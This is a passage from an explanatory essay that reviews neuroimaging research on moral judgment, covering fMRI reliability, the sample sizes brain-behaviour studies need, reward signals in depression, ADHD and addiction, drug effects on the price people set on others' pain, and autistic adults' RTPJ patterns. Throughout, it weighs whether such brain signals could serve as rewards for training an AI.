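### Disagreement about accidents

The relevant evidence for the woman with the coffee comes from Young and Saxe and from Patil and colleagues. People disagree more about accidents than about deliberate harm. In Young and Saxe's experiment, the standard deviation of people's average blame ratings was 0.7 points for accidents and 0.3 for deliberate harm. Some of that gap arises because the average rating for deliberate harm was 3.7 out of 4, which left little room for disagreement. Still, 0.7 is a substantial spread on a scale from 1 to 4, and the participants were fifteen young adults of similar age.

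The evidence linking RTPJ activity to forgiveness is weaker. Young and Saxe calculated 24 correlations between brain activity and blame, covering six regions and four kinds of story. Two passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, whereas about one would be expected to pass by chance if there were no real links. One was the RTPJ result for accidents. The other was the vmPFC result for failed attempts at harm, which Young and Saxe note would not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

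The RTPJ result deserves more credit than that, because it was predicted in advance and had a p-value of 0.007. It also differed significantly from the result for accidents in three of the other five regions. But the prediction about failed attempts did not come true. I would treat the link as a reasonable hypothesis about how people differ, not as a way to tell who is forgiving.

Patil and colleagues used larger samples, but the effects are small. General empathy correlated with harsher judgment of accidents at 0.13 to 0.18, so empathy scores account for about 2% to 3% of the variation between people. A fourth survey found a correlation of about 0.5 between how much people thought the victims suffered and how harshly they judged accidents, but it had only 23 participants and the confidence interval ran from 0.11 to 0.75.

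The link Patil and colleagues found between activity in the empathy network and condemnation could also come partly from changes within each person from one story to the next, not only from differences between people. They analysed many observations from each participant, covering different brain regions and kinds of story.

Another of their experiments shows how easily such changes can happen. They told some participants to share the victim's pain and gave others no instruction. Those given the instruction wanted more punishment for accidents but rated the act about as wrong as the others did, though the difference between these two effects just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). So if Tom's insula responds strongly and he blames the woman, a single scan can't show whether he always feels for victims or was just thinking about the friend that afternoon.

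### Would a second scan give the same answer?

Psychologists deal with this problem by measuring reliability. *Behavioural and Neural Reliability of a Pavlovian‐to‐Instrumental Transfer Task* (2025) defines reliability as the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences in people's true scores. The rest is error. To measure test-retest reliability, researchers test the same people twice and check whether those who scored high the first time do so again.

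The usual statistic is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). For two sessions, one common version is

ICC = (B − E) / (B + E)

where B measures how much people's scores, taken over both sessions, differ from one another, and E measures how inconsistently individuals' scores change between sessions. If B is 7 and E is 3, the ICC is 0.4. An ICC of 1 means that the differences between people were exactly the same both times, and an ICC near 0 means that the first session says nothing about who will score high in the second.

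Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, collected results from 90 experiments, with about a thousand participants in total, that measured how strongly particular brain regions responded during a task. Among the experiments that reported all their results, the average test-retest reliability (ICC) was 0.397. By their standards, an ICC below 0.4 is poor, and interpreting one person's score requires about 0.9. Experiments that reported only their better ICCs averaged 0.705, so selective reporting can make a measure look trustworthy.

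Because some of those experiments were old, Elliott and colleagues also analysed two datasets collected with modern scanners. One came from the Human Connectome Project, a large American brain-imaging study, and the other from a study that has followed people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, since the early 1970s. Across eleven tasks, the ICC for the region each task was meant to activate ranged from 0.067 to 0.485.

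None of these tasks involved moral judgment. The closest was a social task from the Human Connectome Project, in which people think about others' minds. *Investigating the neural substrates of Antagonistic Externalizing and social-cognitive Theory of Mind* cites ICCs of roughly 0.13 to 0.37 for it, depending on the region. Elliott and colleagues got 0.446 when they placed the region around the point of strongest group activity, but that is still far too low to tell us much about one person.

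The scanners themselves are not the problem, since the same machines measured each person's average cortical thickness with an ICC of about 0.95 in one dataset and 0.94 in the other. In *Test-retest reliability of task-based and resting-state blood oxygen level dependence* (2018), Holiga, Sambataro and colleagues compared eight tasks in 30 healthy volunteers and found that reliability also varies a lot between kinds of measurement. Elliott and colleagues think the main problem is that researchers designed most of these tasks to find out what the average brain does.

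Suppose that reading about someone's beliefs raises RTPJ activity by about 1 unit in everybody, that people's true responses differ by about 0.1, and that each measurement is off by about 0.12. Even a small group will almost always show a clear rise. But the errors are slightly larger than the real differences, so the ICC is about 0.4, and a second scan will often rank people in a different order. A task that produces a similar response in everyone is excellent for mapping the brain, but that similarity can make it bad at telling people apart. Young and Saxe found the RTPJ in all fifteen of their participants, which is strong evidence that people have such a region but much weaker evidence about whose region responds most.

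Low reliability also limits how strong a link between brain and behaviour can look:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the brain measure × reliability of the behaviour measure)

If the RTPJ measure had an average reliability of 0.397 and the blame ratings were perfectly reliable, even a perfect true correlation would appear as about 0.63 on average. Young and Saxe observed 0.66. Their RTPJ measure may have been more reliable than most, or chance may have inflated the correlation, which happens easily with fifteen people. Both the brain activity and the blame may also have depended on something temporary, such as how tired or distracted people were that day. The link would then be real but would reflect a temporary state rather than a lasting difference between people.

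### How many people would it take?

A bigger sample makes it possible to detect a weak link across many people, though it doesn't make any one person's scan more reliable. Elliott and colleagues calculated that, with an ICC of 0.397, researchers would need more than 214 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, and more than 2,000 for a true correlation of 0.1. Both figures assume that the behavioural measure is perfect. Patil and colleagues had usable scans from 42 people, and Young and Saxe had them from 15.

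In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) repeatedly drew smaller groups from a dataset of about 50,000 people and measured links between the brain and either cognitive ability or mental health symptoms. With 25 people, roughly the typical size of a brain-imaging study, the 99% confidence interval was the true correlation plus or minus 0.52. Two groups of that size could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same link by chance.

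Individual brain features correlated very weakly with behavioural measures. In the main dataset of 3,928 children, the median correlation was 0.01 in size, and the largest that held up in a second sample was 0.16. In studies with fewer than 500 people, only about 5% of significant results would replicate in another sample of the same size. Small studies can detect only large correlations, and when the true correlations are small, the large ones these studies find are mostly due to chance, yet journals tend to publish them.

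Brain measures might be more strongly linked to moral judgment than to the behaviour Marek and colleagues studied, because Young and Saxe recorded brain activity while people were making the judgments they wanted to explain. Marek and colleagues mostly used brain structure and activity at rest. But they also looked at activity during tasks in the Human Connectome Project, and its correlations with behaviour were about as small.

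The paper by Marek and colleagues drew several replies. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, argued that researchers can use fewer people if they combine signals from across the brain into one predictive model. Marek and colleagues had already found that this helped somewhat, raising their best correlation from 0.16 to 0.39, but they still needed large samples. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, argued for better study design.

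*Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* (2026) re-examined an earlier study that had linked personality to the way brain regions work together. It recommended caution because such research needs thousands of participants and fMRI has poor reliability. It concluded only that this kind of analysis had not established the link, not that personality and the brain are unrelated.

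The wrongness decoder also combines signals from across the brain, but it avoids most of this problem because it predicts how one person's ratings vary from act to act. Marek and colleagues say that such within-person comparisons often work in small samples. The decoder was not built to predict who is stricter than whom, and even the best available data on that question are limited. *The Moral Foundations MRI Collection* (Hopp, Youk and colleagues, 2026) provides scans from 152 healthy adults who all judged the same moral stories. That is a large sample for studying what those people have in common, but finding the weak links that Elliott and colleagues had in mind would take more than ten times as many people.

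### What is secure for groups and for individuals

The best-supported findings concern what people's brains have in common. Marek and colleagues found that averaging about 25 people is enough to show how a group's brains are typically organised. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (2026) mapped brain activity while people worked out what others were thinking, then repeated the experiment with 47 people from more varied backgrounds. Nearly all the main results held up, and the maps from the two groups had correlations between 0.42 and 0.72. The wrongness decoder's ordering of acts also held up in three new groups on two continents.

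Differences between groups are less certain. Surveys support the claim that liberals and conservatives tend to stress different moral concerns, but the evidence that their brains respond differently to moral violations comes from one sample of 64 people. Even if that finding replicates, it would describe an average difference between overlapping groups, so an engineer couldn't use it to work out what a particular conservative thinks about the woman with the coffee.

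A person's judgments are the best evidence of how they differ from other people. If Mira excuses twenty accidents out of twenty, and does so again a month later, we have learned something lasting about her. A single scan of her brain is much weaker evidence of how she differs from Tom. Researchers can map one person's brain precisely by scanning that person many times. Until someone does this for moral judgment, we have to rely on single sessions, which could easily suggest that Mira's RTPJ responds more strongly than Tom's when the opposite is true.

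## How much do reward signals differ, between people and within one person?

Low reliability is a problem for any brain measure, but reward signals are also hard to compare between people. Engineers who use RLHB's extra reward term, taken from the ventral striatum or the vmPFC, treat a bigger signal as a sign of a better answer. If they simply add up several people's signals, they also assume that the person with the bigger signal cares more. Suppose Mira's ventral striatum responds 1 unit more to the answer that excuses the woman with the coffee than to the answer that blames her. Tom's responds 2 units more to the answer that blames her, so blame gets the higher total. That makes sense if Tom cares twice as much as Mira, but not if Mira's signal is smaller because she is depressed, took a pill that morning, or already expected the answer she got.

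### Expecting, receiving and being surprised

Researchers usually measure reward signals with money. In the monetary incentive delay task, a cue tells people whether they can win money, avoid losing some, or neither. After a delay, a target appears and they must quickly press a button. The computer adjusts the time limit to keep the success rate steady. According to *Dynamic modeling in neurocognitive frameworks of childhood ADHD*, the delay lets researchers separate the response to expecting a reward from the response to the result.

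They also look for prediction errors, the difference between the reward someone gets and the reward they expected:

δ = r − V

Here r is the value of the reward and V is what the person expected. After each result, the person's expectation moves some fraction of the way towards r. Researchers can't observe V directly, so they estimate it with a learning model and look for brain activity that rises and falls with δ.

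Suppose Mira and Tom would both enjoy a prize equally, but Mira has learned better than Tom that a certain cue predicts it.

| | Value of the prize | Expectation at the cue | Prediction error when it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Tom | 10 | 4 | 6 |

Mira and Tom value the prize equally, but Mira seems to care twice as much as Tom if we scan them at the cue, and Tom seems to care three times as much as Mira if we scan them when the prize arrives and pick up the prediction error. This would be a problem for RLHB because raters would come to expect good answers as a model improved. A reward term that mostly measured prediction errors could then shrink while the answers got better.

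Reward regions also respond to things other than reward. Donoso notes that the ventral striatum is involved in effort, the search for novelty and the confirmation of a new rule, while the vmPFC also reflects confidence. Donoso suggests recording several of these regions at once and controlling for the unwanted influences. This could help, but engineers would need an independent measure of novelty or effort to know what to subtract.

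### Depression, ADHD and addiction

One of the main symptoms of depression is anhedonia, a loss of pleasure or interest, so reward signals may differ between depressed and healthy people. *Reward Processing in Depression* (2018) combined 38 fMRI and 12 EEG studies. Some compared depressed people with healthy people, while others looked at people at high risk of depression or at the severity of symptoms.

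The clearest fMRI result came when people received a reward. Of 14 whole-brain studies, 13 reported a weaker response in the striatum in depression. The difference was in the caudate, which lies mostly above the ventral striatum. Twelve whole-brain studies of anticipation showed no consistent difference. A difference appeared after the researchers added studies of chosen regions, but such studies can find differences only in those regions.

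This method shows where studies agree but doesn't measure how large the difference is. The EEG studies do measure this, using feedback-related negativity, the difference between the brain's responses to losing and to winning. It was smaller in people with depression, with d = 0.38, meaning that the two groups' averages were 0.38 standard deviations apart. If both groups have bell-shaped distributions of equal width, they overlap by about 85%. Under the same assumption, a randomly chosen depressed person would have a smaller feedback-related negativity than a randomly chosen healthy person about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

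The EEG effect was 0.50 in people under 18 and 0.26 in adults. The confidence interval for adults ran from −0.16 to 0.68, so the effect may be absent in them. The difference between the two age groups was not significant.

Other meta-analyses disagree about where the differences are. *Meta-analysis of Reward Processing in Major Depressive Disorder Reveals Distinct Abnormalities* (2018) covered 794 patients and found weaker responses in the ventral striatum but stronger ones in the orbitofrontal cortex, a value-related area next to the vmPFC. An engineer who recorded only one of these regions would conclude that depressed people value rewards less or more, depending on the region. *Common neural deficits across reward functions in major depression* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined 18 studies of adults. It found weaker activity in the thalamus and parts of the prefrontal cortex when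 people anticipated rewards, but weaker activity in the striatum only when they received rewards or learned from them. *Distinct neural signatures of reward processing* (2026) found just one difference in depression, again a weaker caudate response on receiving a reward.

That caudate result is the most consistent of these findings, but RLHB would most likely use the ventral striatum instead. *Reward-Related Brain Function as an Endophenotype in the Mood-Psychosis Spectrum* (2026) measured the ventral striatum's response during anticipation and found no significant difference between patients and healthy people, and no clear link to depressive symptoms. A critical review, *Great Expectations* (2020), concluded that these brain measures are unsuitable for predicting who will become depressed, but that better measurement might change this.

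In ADHD, the difference during anticipation is somewhat larger. In pooled studies, the ventral striatal response is weaker by d = 0.48 to 0.58, which still leaves the groups overlapping by nearly 80%. *Abnormal Striatal BOLD Responses to Reward Anticipation and Reward Delivery in ADHD* (2014), a small study, found a clear striatal response in its control group during the wait for a reward, but no significant response in its ADHD group. Yet among people without ADHD, the more impulsive tend to have stronger ventral striatal responses, even though impulsivity is a core feature of ADHD. So even for a single trait, a weak response doesn't mean the same thing in every group.

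This problem is easier to see in addiction, where the difference between groups can change direction within a single trial. *Disruption of Reward Processing in Addiction* (Luijten, Schellekens and colleagues, 2017) combined 25 studies covering 643 people with an addiction and 609 without. While waiting for money, people addicted to drugs or gambling had weaker striatal responses than the comparison group. When the money came, people with drug addictions had stronger responses in the ventral striatum, whereas people with gambling addictions had weaker ones in the dorsal (upper) striatum.

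For drug addiction, Luijten and colleagues suggest a problem with learning. This roughly matches Tom's row in the table, where someone who hasn't fully learned what the cue means expects less and is then more surprised. In an interview published as *Brain-Reward Circuit Both Under and Over Responsive in Addiction and Gambling*, they called the idea speculative because striatal activity alone can't show which process is impaired.

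A rival idea is that the striatum responds too much when reminders of the addiction are present and too little when they are absent. *Striatal ups or downs?* (Goudriaan, 2023) tested this by showing people addiction-related pictures during a reward task. People with alcohol use disorder had weaker activity in the reward system, but neither they nor people with gambling disorder differed from healthy people in the striatum itself.

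### The same person on another day

Even if these group differences were settled, a single scan would be a poor measure of one person's reward response. *Precision Imaging for Intraindividual Investigation of the Reward Response* (2025) scanned a small group of people repeatedly. Test-retest reliability was 0.07 to 0.15 for the monetary incentive delay task and about 0 to 0.36 for a second reward task. People's responses varied widely from session to session, with no significant overall trend to explain the variation. These estimates are rough because the sample was small, but they are well below the already poor average that Elliott and colleagues found for fMRI tasks in general.

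Reliability may also depend on whom researchers scan. In *Striatal Response to Reward Anticipation as a Biomarker for Schizophrenia*, Carruzzo, Kaliuzhna and colleagues (2024) measured this response in the ventral striatum twice over three months. Its reliability was moderate in healthy people and poor in people with schizophrenia. An engineer who tested a reward signal only on healthy volunteers would therefore overestimate its reliability in others.

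Some of the change in a person's reward signals over time may have nothing to do with how much they enjoy things. In *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression*, Ventorp, Asp and colleagues (2026) randomly gave patients with anhedonia either pramipexole, a drug that mimics dopamine, or a placebo for nine weeks. They scanned 48 of the patients before and after. The ventral striatum's response to a possible large reward fell in the placebo group and held roughly steady in the drug group (a difference of 0.64 standard deviations). The researchers think the placebo group may have got used to the task.

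Over the same nine weeks, the placebo patients' anhedonia improved slightly, by 2.4 points on a scale from 14 to 56. That figure covers the whole placebo group, and only some of them had scans. Still, the falling brain signal probably didn't mean that these patients were enjoying life less. The drug reduced anhedonia by about 4 points more than the placebo. Patients on the drug whose striatal response rose more tended to improve more, but for anhedonia this link was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

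### Selling electric shocks

Everything so far concerns rewards for oneself, usually money. Moral choices depend more on how people weigh their own gain against harm to someone else. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) measured this directly in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* and tested whether common medicines change it.

Two volunteers came to each session and never saw each other. The researchers first adjusted an electric shock for each person until it was mildly painful but tolerable. One volunteer, the decider, then made 172 choices between less money with fewer shocks and more money with more shocks. The decider always got the money. The shocks would go to the decider in half the choices and to the other, anonymous volunteer in the rest. At the end, the computer carried out one of the choices, so any of them might count. The researchers also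 varied whether pressing a key led to more shocks or fewer, to separate a dislike of causing pain from a reluctance to press keys.

They summarised each person's choices with a model. Leaving out its adjustment for people's extra dislike of losses, the value of switching to the other option is

ΔV = (1 − κ)·Δm − κ·Δs

where Δm is the extra money and Δs is the number of extra shocks. Each person has one κ for shocks to themselves and another for shocks to the stranger. Someone with κ = 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit, while someone with κ close to 1 would give up a great deal to avoid one shock. The person is indifferent when each extra shock brings κ/(1 − κ) of extra money. If we count money in pounds, a κ of 0.3 means a price of about 43p per shock.

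In the first experiment, 89 healthy people took either a placebo or 30 mg of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases serotonin signalling. People on the placebo wanted about 35p per shock to themselves and 44p per shock to the stranger. Crockett and colleagues call this preference for hurting themselves rather than a stranger "hyperaltruistic", and they had found it in an earlier study. Citalopram raised these amounts to about 60p and 73p, so on average people chose 30 fewer shocks for themselves and 35 fewer for the stranger over the whole task.

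In the second experiment, 86 people took either a placebo or 150 mg of levodopa, which raises dopamine levels. Levodopa didn't significantly change either price, but it shrank the gap between them (p = 0.04). People who took it chose about ten more shocks for the stranger than people who took the placebo did.

Neither drug changed people's pain thresholds, and changes in mood or impulsive key-pressing didn't explain the results. The citalopram result is fairly convincing because it appeared in both the model and the raw number of shocks. It was also larger in lighter people, who got more of the drug for their weight (though weight may also be linked to a person's own serotonin levels). The levodopa result is weaker and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. In the raw choices, the change in the gap was not significant (p = 0.08), and a direct test didn't show that the two drugs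 affected the gap differently.

Crockett and colleagues measured choices rather than brain signals, and they gave the drug and the placebo to different people, so they didn't observe any one person's price changing. But they assigned people at random, so the drug is the best explanation for the difference between the groups, and at least some people on citalopram must have chosen differently than they would have on the placebo. A single dose in a healthy volunteer may work differently from months of treatment in a patient.

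If Mira follows the average, she would shock a stranger for 44p on an ordinary day but would want 73p three hours after taking citalopram. An AI that learned from her choices would learn a different price for pain depending on whether she had taken the drug when engineers tested her. Brain recordings wouldn't solve this, because they too would come from a brain that was either on or off the drug.

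Even the price depends on more than how much someone cares. Crockett and colleagues suggest that people may charge more for hurting a stranger out of caution, because they don't know how badly the shocks will hurt. Levodopa might then narrow the gap by making people feel surer about the stranger's pain, rather than by making them care less. It reduced people's tendency to decide more slowly for the stranger than for themselves, which fits this idea. Crockett and colleagues also suggest another explanation: the brain may treat a shock to someone else as a sign of safety for oneself, and levodopa may strengthen that signal.

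### What a weak signal could mean

Suppose that Mira is depressed and her ventral striatum reliably responds less than Tom's over many scans. An engineer would have to make several assumptions to conclude that she cares less than he does about the woman with the coffee.

A difference between two people's fMRI signals may not reflect a difference in nerve activity, because the same activity can produce different signals if their blood vessels respond differently. Drugs can also change blood flow. *Investigating the effect of increased dopamine signaling on cerebral blood flow* (2026) found that people who took a single low dose of amisulpride had more blood flow in the ventral striatum than people who took a placebo, whether or not they were depressed. That increase may itself reflect more dopamine activity, so engineers can't just subtract it as noise. Blood flow probably doesn't fully explain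 the weaker reward response in depression, because EEG also shows a weaker response and doesn't depend on blood flow. But the EEG evidence is much better for teenagers than for adults.

The engineer also has to assume that the nerve activity reflects how much Mira values the outcome, not what she expected. As the table showed, two people who value a prize equally can respond very differently to it. The EEG measure is also ambiguous because it is the difference between a person's responses to losing and to winning, which can shrink when either wins or losses mean less to them.

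Even a difference in value could be a difference in wanting (the motivation to get something) or in liking (the pleasure of having it). Daniels, Wellan and colleagues (2025), in *Anhedonia relates to reduced striatal reward anticipation in depression*, studied wanting in 227 people, including patients with depression, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Among depressed patients, those who reported more anhedonia (less interest and energy) had weaker responses in the left putamen, another part of the striatum, while they waited for a reward. Patients with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder didn't show this pattern, and in healthy people it was reversed, although hardly any of them reported anhedonia. A decoder trained to infer anhedonia from depressed patients' putamen activity would therefore be inaccurate for other people.

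None of the clinical evidence above supports the last assumption, that a weak response to rewards for oneself means a weak concern for others. Of the 38 fMRI studies in *Reward Processing in Depression*, 32 used money. Zhao and colleagues left out studies that used social rewards, such as facial expressions, because the brain may process those differently. Someone who gets little pleasure from winning £5 may still refuse to hurt a stranger for it. Only seven of the 38 studies found that depressed and healthy people behaved differently in the task, so a weaker brain response often came without any visible difference in behaviour.

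Other behavioural evidence suggests that depression affects some parts of reward processing more than others, so a single number for "reward" would mix different effects together. *Reward-Processing Behavior in Depressed Participants Relative to Healthy Volunteers* (2020) found the largest difference between the two groups, 0.64 standard deviations, in how far rewards bias people's responses. Learning from feedback differed by 0.35, and the speed with which people act to get a reward differed by only 0.08, which was not significant.

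### What a designer would have to measure

A designer could separate expectation from value by varying the size and probability of a reward independently and asking people what they expect before each result. If Mira's weak signal came from low expectations, it should be weak at the cue but strong when a good result surprised her. If she valued the result less, her response should stay weak even when her expectations matched Tom's. Asking people how much they want something beforehand and how much they enjoy it afterwards would help to distinguish wanting from liking.

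The designer could measure each person's resting blood flow with the kind of scan used in the amisulpride experiment, and check how strongly their blood vessels respond to something unrelated to value, such as a flashing pattern. Recording EEG would add a signal that doesn't depend on blood flow. The designer would also need several sessions per person and a record of what medication they took and when. Rescaling could then put Mira's and Tom's signals in similar numerical ranges, but it couldn't show whether the original gap came from blood flow, expectation or concern.

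To find out how much people care about others, the designer would need choices that involve real sacrifice and affect someone else, like those in the shock experiment. These choices should also vary how much people know about the other person's pain, to separate concern from caution. The designer could then work out how much people will give up to spare someone else harm, and compare that amount with the brain signal. If the two disagreed, the amount would usually be the better guide, since it at least measures a sacrifice people are willing to make.

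Donoso's best reply is that some reward signals are automatic, so people can't adjust them to look good, as they can with a rating or a choice. That could be useful when people have a reason to hide what they want. But an automatic signal can still measure the wrong thing. The patients on placebo in the pramipexole trial presumably didn't decide to let their striatal responses fall, yet the fall probably reflected familiarity with the task.

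## What do autism and alexithymia show?

Research on autism has found a distinction in people's judgments that seems to be missing from a brain signal. Autism is a developmental condition that affects social communication. On average, autistic people find it harder than others to work out what someone else is thinking, so psychologists have asked whether they judge accidents differently. Someone who gives little weight to what the woman with the coffee believed would judge her mainly by her friend's illness.

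In *Decoding moral judgments from neural representations of intentions*, Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues (2013) looked for signs of this in the RTPJ. They began with 23 neurotypical adults, who read short stories in a scanner. In one story, the reader's cousin is allergic to peanuts. The last line varied, so that in one version "you had no idea" about the allergy and in the other you knew. Each person read only one version of each story and then rated how much blame they deserved, from 1 to 4.

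### Comparing patterns within a region

Koster-Hale and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the pattern of activity within the RTPJ, as opposed to its overall level, depended on intent. They located each person's RTPJ with a separate task and split the scans into two halves. For each half, they worked out how strongly every voxel responded to accidents and to deliberate harm. Then they compared the halves. Here is an invented region with only four voxels:

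| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, first half | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Accidents, second half | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Deliberate harm, second half | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The average response is 3 in every row, so overall activity does not distinguish the accidents from the deliberate case. But the two accident patterns correlate at 0.9, while the first accident pattern and the deliberate pattern correlate at only 0.3, so this region's activity carries information about intent. If the two correlations were equal, this method would find no such information.

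The real difference was much smaller. Koster-Hale and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more groups, of 16 and 14 students, using different stories. Across all 53 neurotypical adults, the correlation in the RTPJ averaged about 0.74 for stories of the same kind and 0.67 for stories of different kinds. The p-values in the three experiments were 0.02, 0.01 and 0.034. Each is weak evidence on its own, but the results are stronger together because all three point in the same direction, and the combined p-value was 0.0002. The other three regions they tested, which also respond when people think about minds, didn't show the difference.

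People with more distinct RTPJ patterns also distinguished more between accidents and deliberate harm in their ratings. The correlation was 0.6 among the 29 people who gave moral judgments and had usable data. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.79, so the link is probably real but could be weak or strong.

### Sixteen autistic adults

In the fourth experiment, 16 autistic adults read the same stories as the first group. Their RTPJ patterns distinguished harmful acts from neutral ones as well as the neurotypical adults' patterns did. But Koster-Hale and colleagues found no difference between their patterns for accidental and deliberate harm, in the RTPJ or in the other three regions.

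Noisy scans don't seem to explain this result. The two groups moved about equally in the scanner, and the autistic adults' patterns were, if anything, slightly more consistent from one half of the scans to the other. The autistic adults' RTPJ seemed to respond to all harmful acts in much the same way.

Yet the autistic adults judged deliberate harm far more harshly than accidents:

| | Deliberate harm, 1 to 4 | Accidents, 1 to 4 | Deliberate harm, standardised | Accidents, standardised |
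|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotypical adults | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.38 |
| Autistic adults | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.0 | −0.23 |

The standardised ratings measure how many standard deviations a judgment lies above or below that person's average. This corrects for some people mostly using the top of the scale and others the bottom. On either measure, the gap between deliberate harm and accidents was nearly four fifths as large in the autistic group as in the neurotypical group.

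Suppose engineers used RTPJ patterns to teach an AI which harms differ morally. If the patterns came from these autistic adults, the AI would learn to treat the woman who mistook poison for sugar like someone who poisoned a friend on purpose. It would learn the difference if the engineers used the same adults' ratings instead.

The group difference is uncertain. Koster-Hale and colleagues tested whether RTPJ patterns distinguished intent better in neurotypical than in autistic adults, and found p = 0.03. When they compared 15 people from each group, matched for age, sex and IQ, they found p = 0.02. Both results are close to the usual threshold of 0.05 and come from the same small sample.

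The ratings are even more limited. Because of errors and an equipment theft, the researchers had ratings from only 11 of the 16 autistic adults and 20 of the 23 neurotypical adults. The autistic adults blamed accidents more, with p = 0.03 for standardised ratings and 0.05 for raw ones. But the researchers tested for a difference in one direction only, and testing for both would roughly double the p-values. They also tested whether the gap between ratings of accidents and deliberate harm differed between the groups, and got p = 0.03 with standardised ratings but 0.3 with raw ones.

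### What a missing pattern could mean

Even if the autistic adults' RTPJ patterns didn't depend on intent, this wouldn't show that the adults had failed to understand intent. Koster-Hale and colleagues ran the same analysis on scans from 30 neurotypical people, comparing failed attempts at harm with neutral acts. The RTPJ patterns didn't differ between those either, although neurotypical people do see a moral difference between trying to poison a friend and making a cup of coffee.

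The limited resolution of fMRI may explain such a failure. Each voxel in these scans measured 3 by 3 by 4 millimetres and contained a huge number of nerve cells. The method works only if cells that respond to accidents and cells that respond to deliberate harm cluster in somewhat different places. If they are thoroughly mixed, the brain region can hold the information without it showing up in the scan. The autistic adults may also have used other parts of the brain to tell the two kinds of harm apart. A search of the whole brain found no such region in them, but the search wasn't very sensitive, since it also missed the RTPJ in all 53 neurotypical adults analysed together.

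Many neurotypical people may also lack a clear pattern. Koster-Hale and colleagues split the neurotypical adults who had given ratings into halves by how much their judgments depended on intent. The whole-brain search identified the RTPJ in the half with the larger gap (1.7 standard deviations on average), but no region in the other half, where the gap averaged 1.1. The autistic adults' gap averaged about 1.2. Some of the apparent difference between autistic and neurotypical brains may therefore reflect how much weight people put on intent, whatever their diagnosis.

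The link between patterns and judgments also differed between the groups. Among the 11 autistic adults with ratings, those with more distinct RTPJ patterns tended to distinguish less between accidents and deliberate harm (r = −0.54). This correlation was not significant (confidence interval about −0.86 to 0.09), but it differed significantly from the neurotypical correlation (p = 0.003). An engineer who learned from neurotypical adults that a distinct pattern indicates a forgiving person would have no good reason to apply that rule to autistic adults.

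### Who is in the public dataset?

The scans from the first and fourth experiments are in a public-domain dataset, *Moral judgments of intentional and accidental moral violations across Harm and Purity domains* (Brown, Dungan and colleagues, 2016). Karpov and colleagues used these scans in their attempt to fine-tune language models on moral judgments. If Koster-Hale and colleagues are right, the RTPJ data that Karpov and colleagues used reflected intent in some participants but not in others.

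The number of autistic participants is unclear. Koster-Hale and colleagues report 23 neurotypical and 16 autistic adults, but Hopp and colleagues, who reused the data to test their decoder for moral wrongness, report 25 and 14. Both counts add up to the 39 people listed on the dataset's page, which doesn't divide them by diagnosis.

A third paper could explain both counts. Tsoi, Dungan and colleagues (2018) analysed the same series of scans in *Neural substrates for moral judgments of psychological versus physical harm* and counted 25 neurotypical and 16 autistic adults, 41 in total. If the public release left out two of the autistic adults, 25 neurotypical and 14 autistic adults would remain.

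The ages don't fit this explanation, though. Tsoi and colleagues give an average age of 31.13 for the 16 autistic adults, and Hopp and colleagues give 33.35 for their 14. If the 14 were the same people minus two, the ages of the two who were left out would add up to about 31. But the youngest autistic participant was 20, so any two ages must add up to at least 40. Either one of the papers contains a mistake or the researchers recorded ages at different times.

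The autistic share of the dataset is 41% by one count and 36% by the other. Comparing the two groups, or checking whether an AI trained on these scans fits both, requires a diagnosis for each scan. Mislabeling two of 14 or 16 people could easily change a result with a p-value of 0.03.

### How autistic people judge accidents

Other experiments support the idea that autistic and neurotypical adults differ specifically in how they judge accidents. Moran (2011) found no difference between the two groups on a standard test of understanding false beliefs. The groups also judged neutral acts, failed attempts and deliberate harm similarly, and differed only on accidents. Neurotypical adults judged accidents less wrong than failed attempts to cause harm, but autistic adults did not reliably do so.

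The autistic adults could work out that someone had a false belief, but seemed to give it less weight when judging. They may have had difficulty using the information quickly, or they may hold a different moral view, for example that people should check what is in a jar before stirring the contents into someone's drink. We can't tell which from the ratings alone.

Koster-Hale and colleagues might have found a smaller difference with a slower task. In their experiment, the line about intent appeared four seconds before the question about blame, and people then had four seconds to answer. The review *Disgust Processing and Potential Relationships with Behaviors in Autism* cites evidence that young autistic people can often work out others' mental states as well as their peers if they have more time.

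The review also describes a study in which autistic adults judged both deliberate and accidental wrongs more strictly than other people did. In Koster-Hale and colleagues' study, however, autistic participants blamed deliberate harm slightly less than neurotypical adults did, at least in standardised ratings. The evidence that autistic people judge accidents more strictly is more consistent across studies than the evidence that they are stricter in general.

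*Dual process in moral decision making in autistic adults without intellectual disability* reports that autistic and neurotypical adults made mostly the same decisions in moral dilemmas. They differed in how acceptable they found the action in a story about an accidental collision. They also gave different justifications in several cases, including the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by diverting a trolley towards one. An AI trained only on people's verdicts would not learn those differences in reasoning.

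The wording of a story can also change the result. In *Emotional descriptions increase accidental harm punishment* (2023), researchers scanned 30 autistic and 27 neurotypical adults while they decided how much to punish a character for harming people or damaging their property. Everyone read twelve accidental and twelve deliberate cases. About half of each group read graphic descriptions of the harm, and the rest read plain ones. The graphic wording led the autistic adults to punish accidents more.

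The size of this effect is uncertain because each combination of group and wording had only about 15 people. If the effect is real, an autistic person's judgment of an accident depends partly on how the researcher describes the injury. Engineers who recorded the same people with the same equipment could then make their AI harsher or more lenient just by rewriting the stories.

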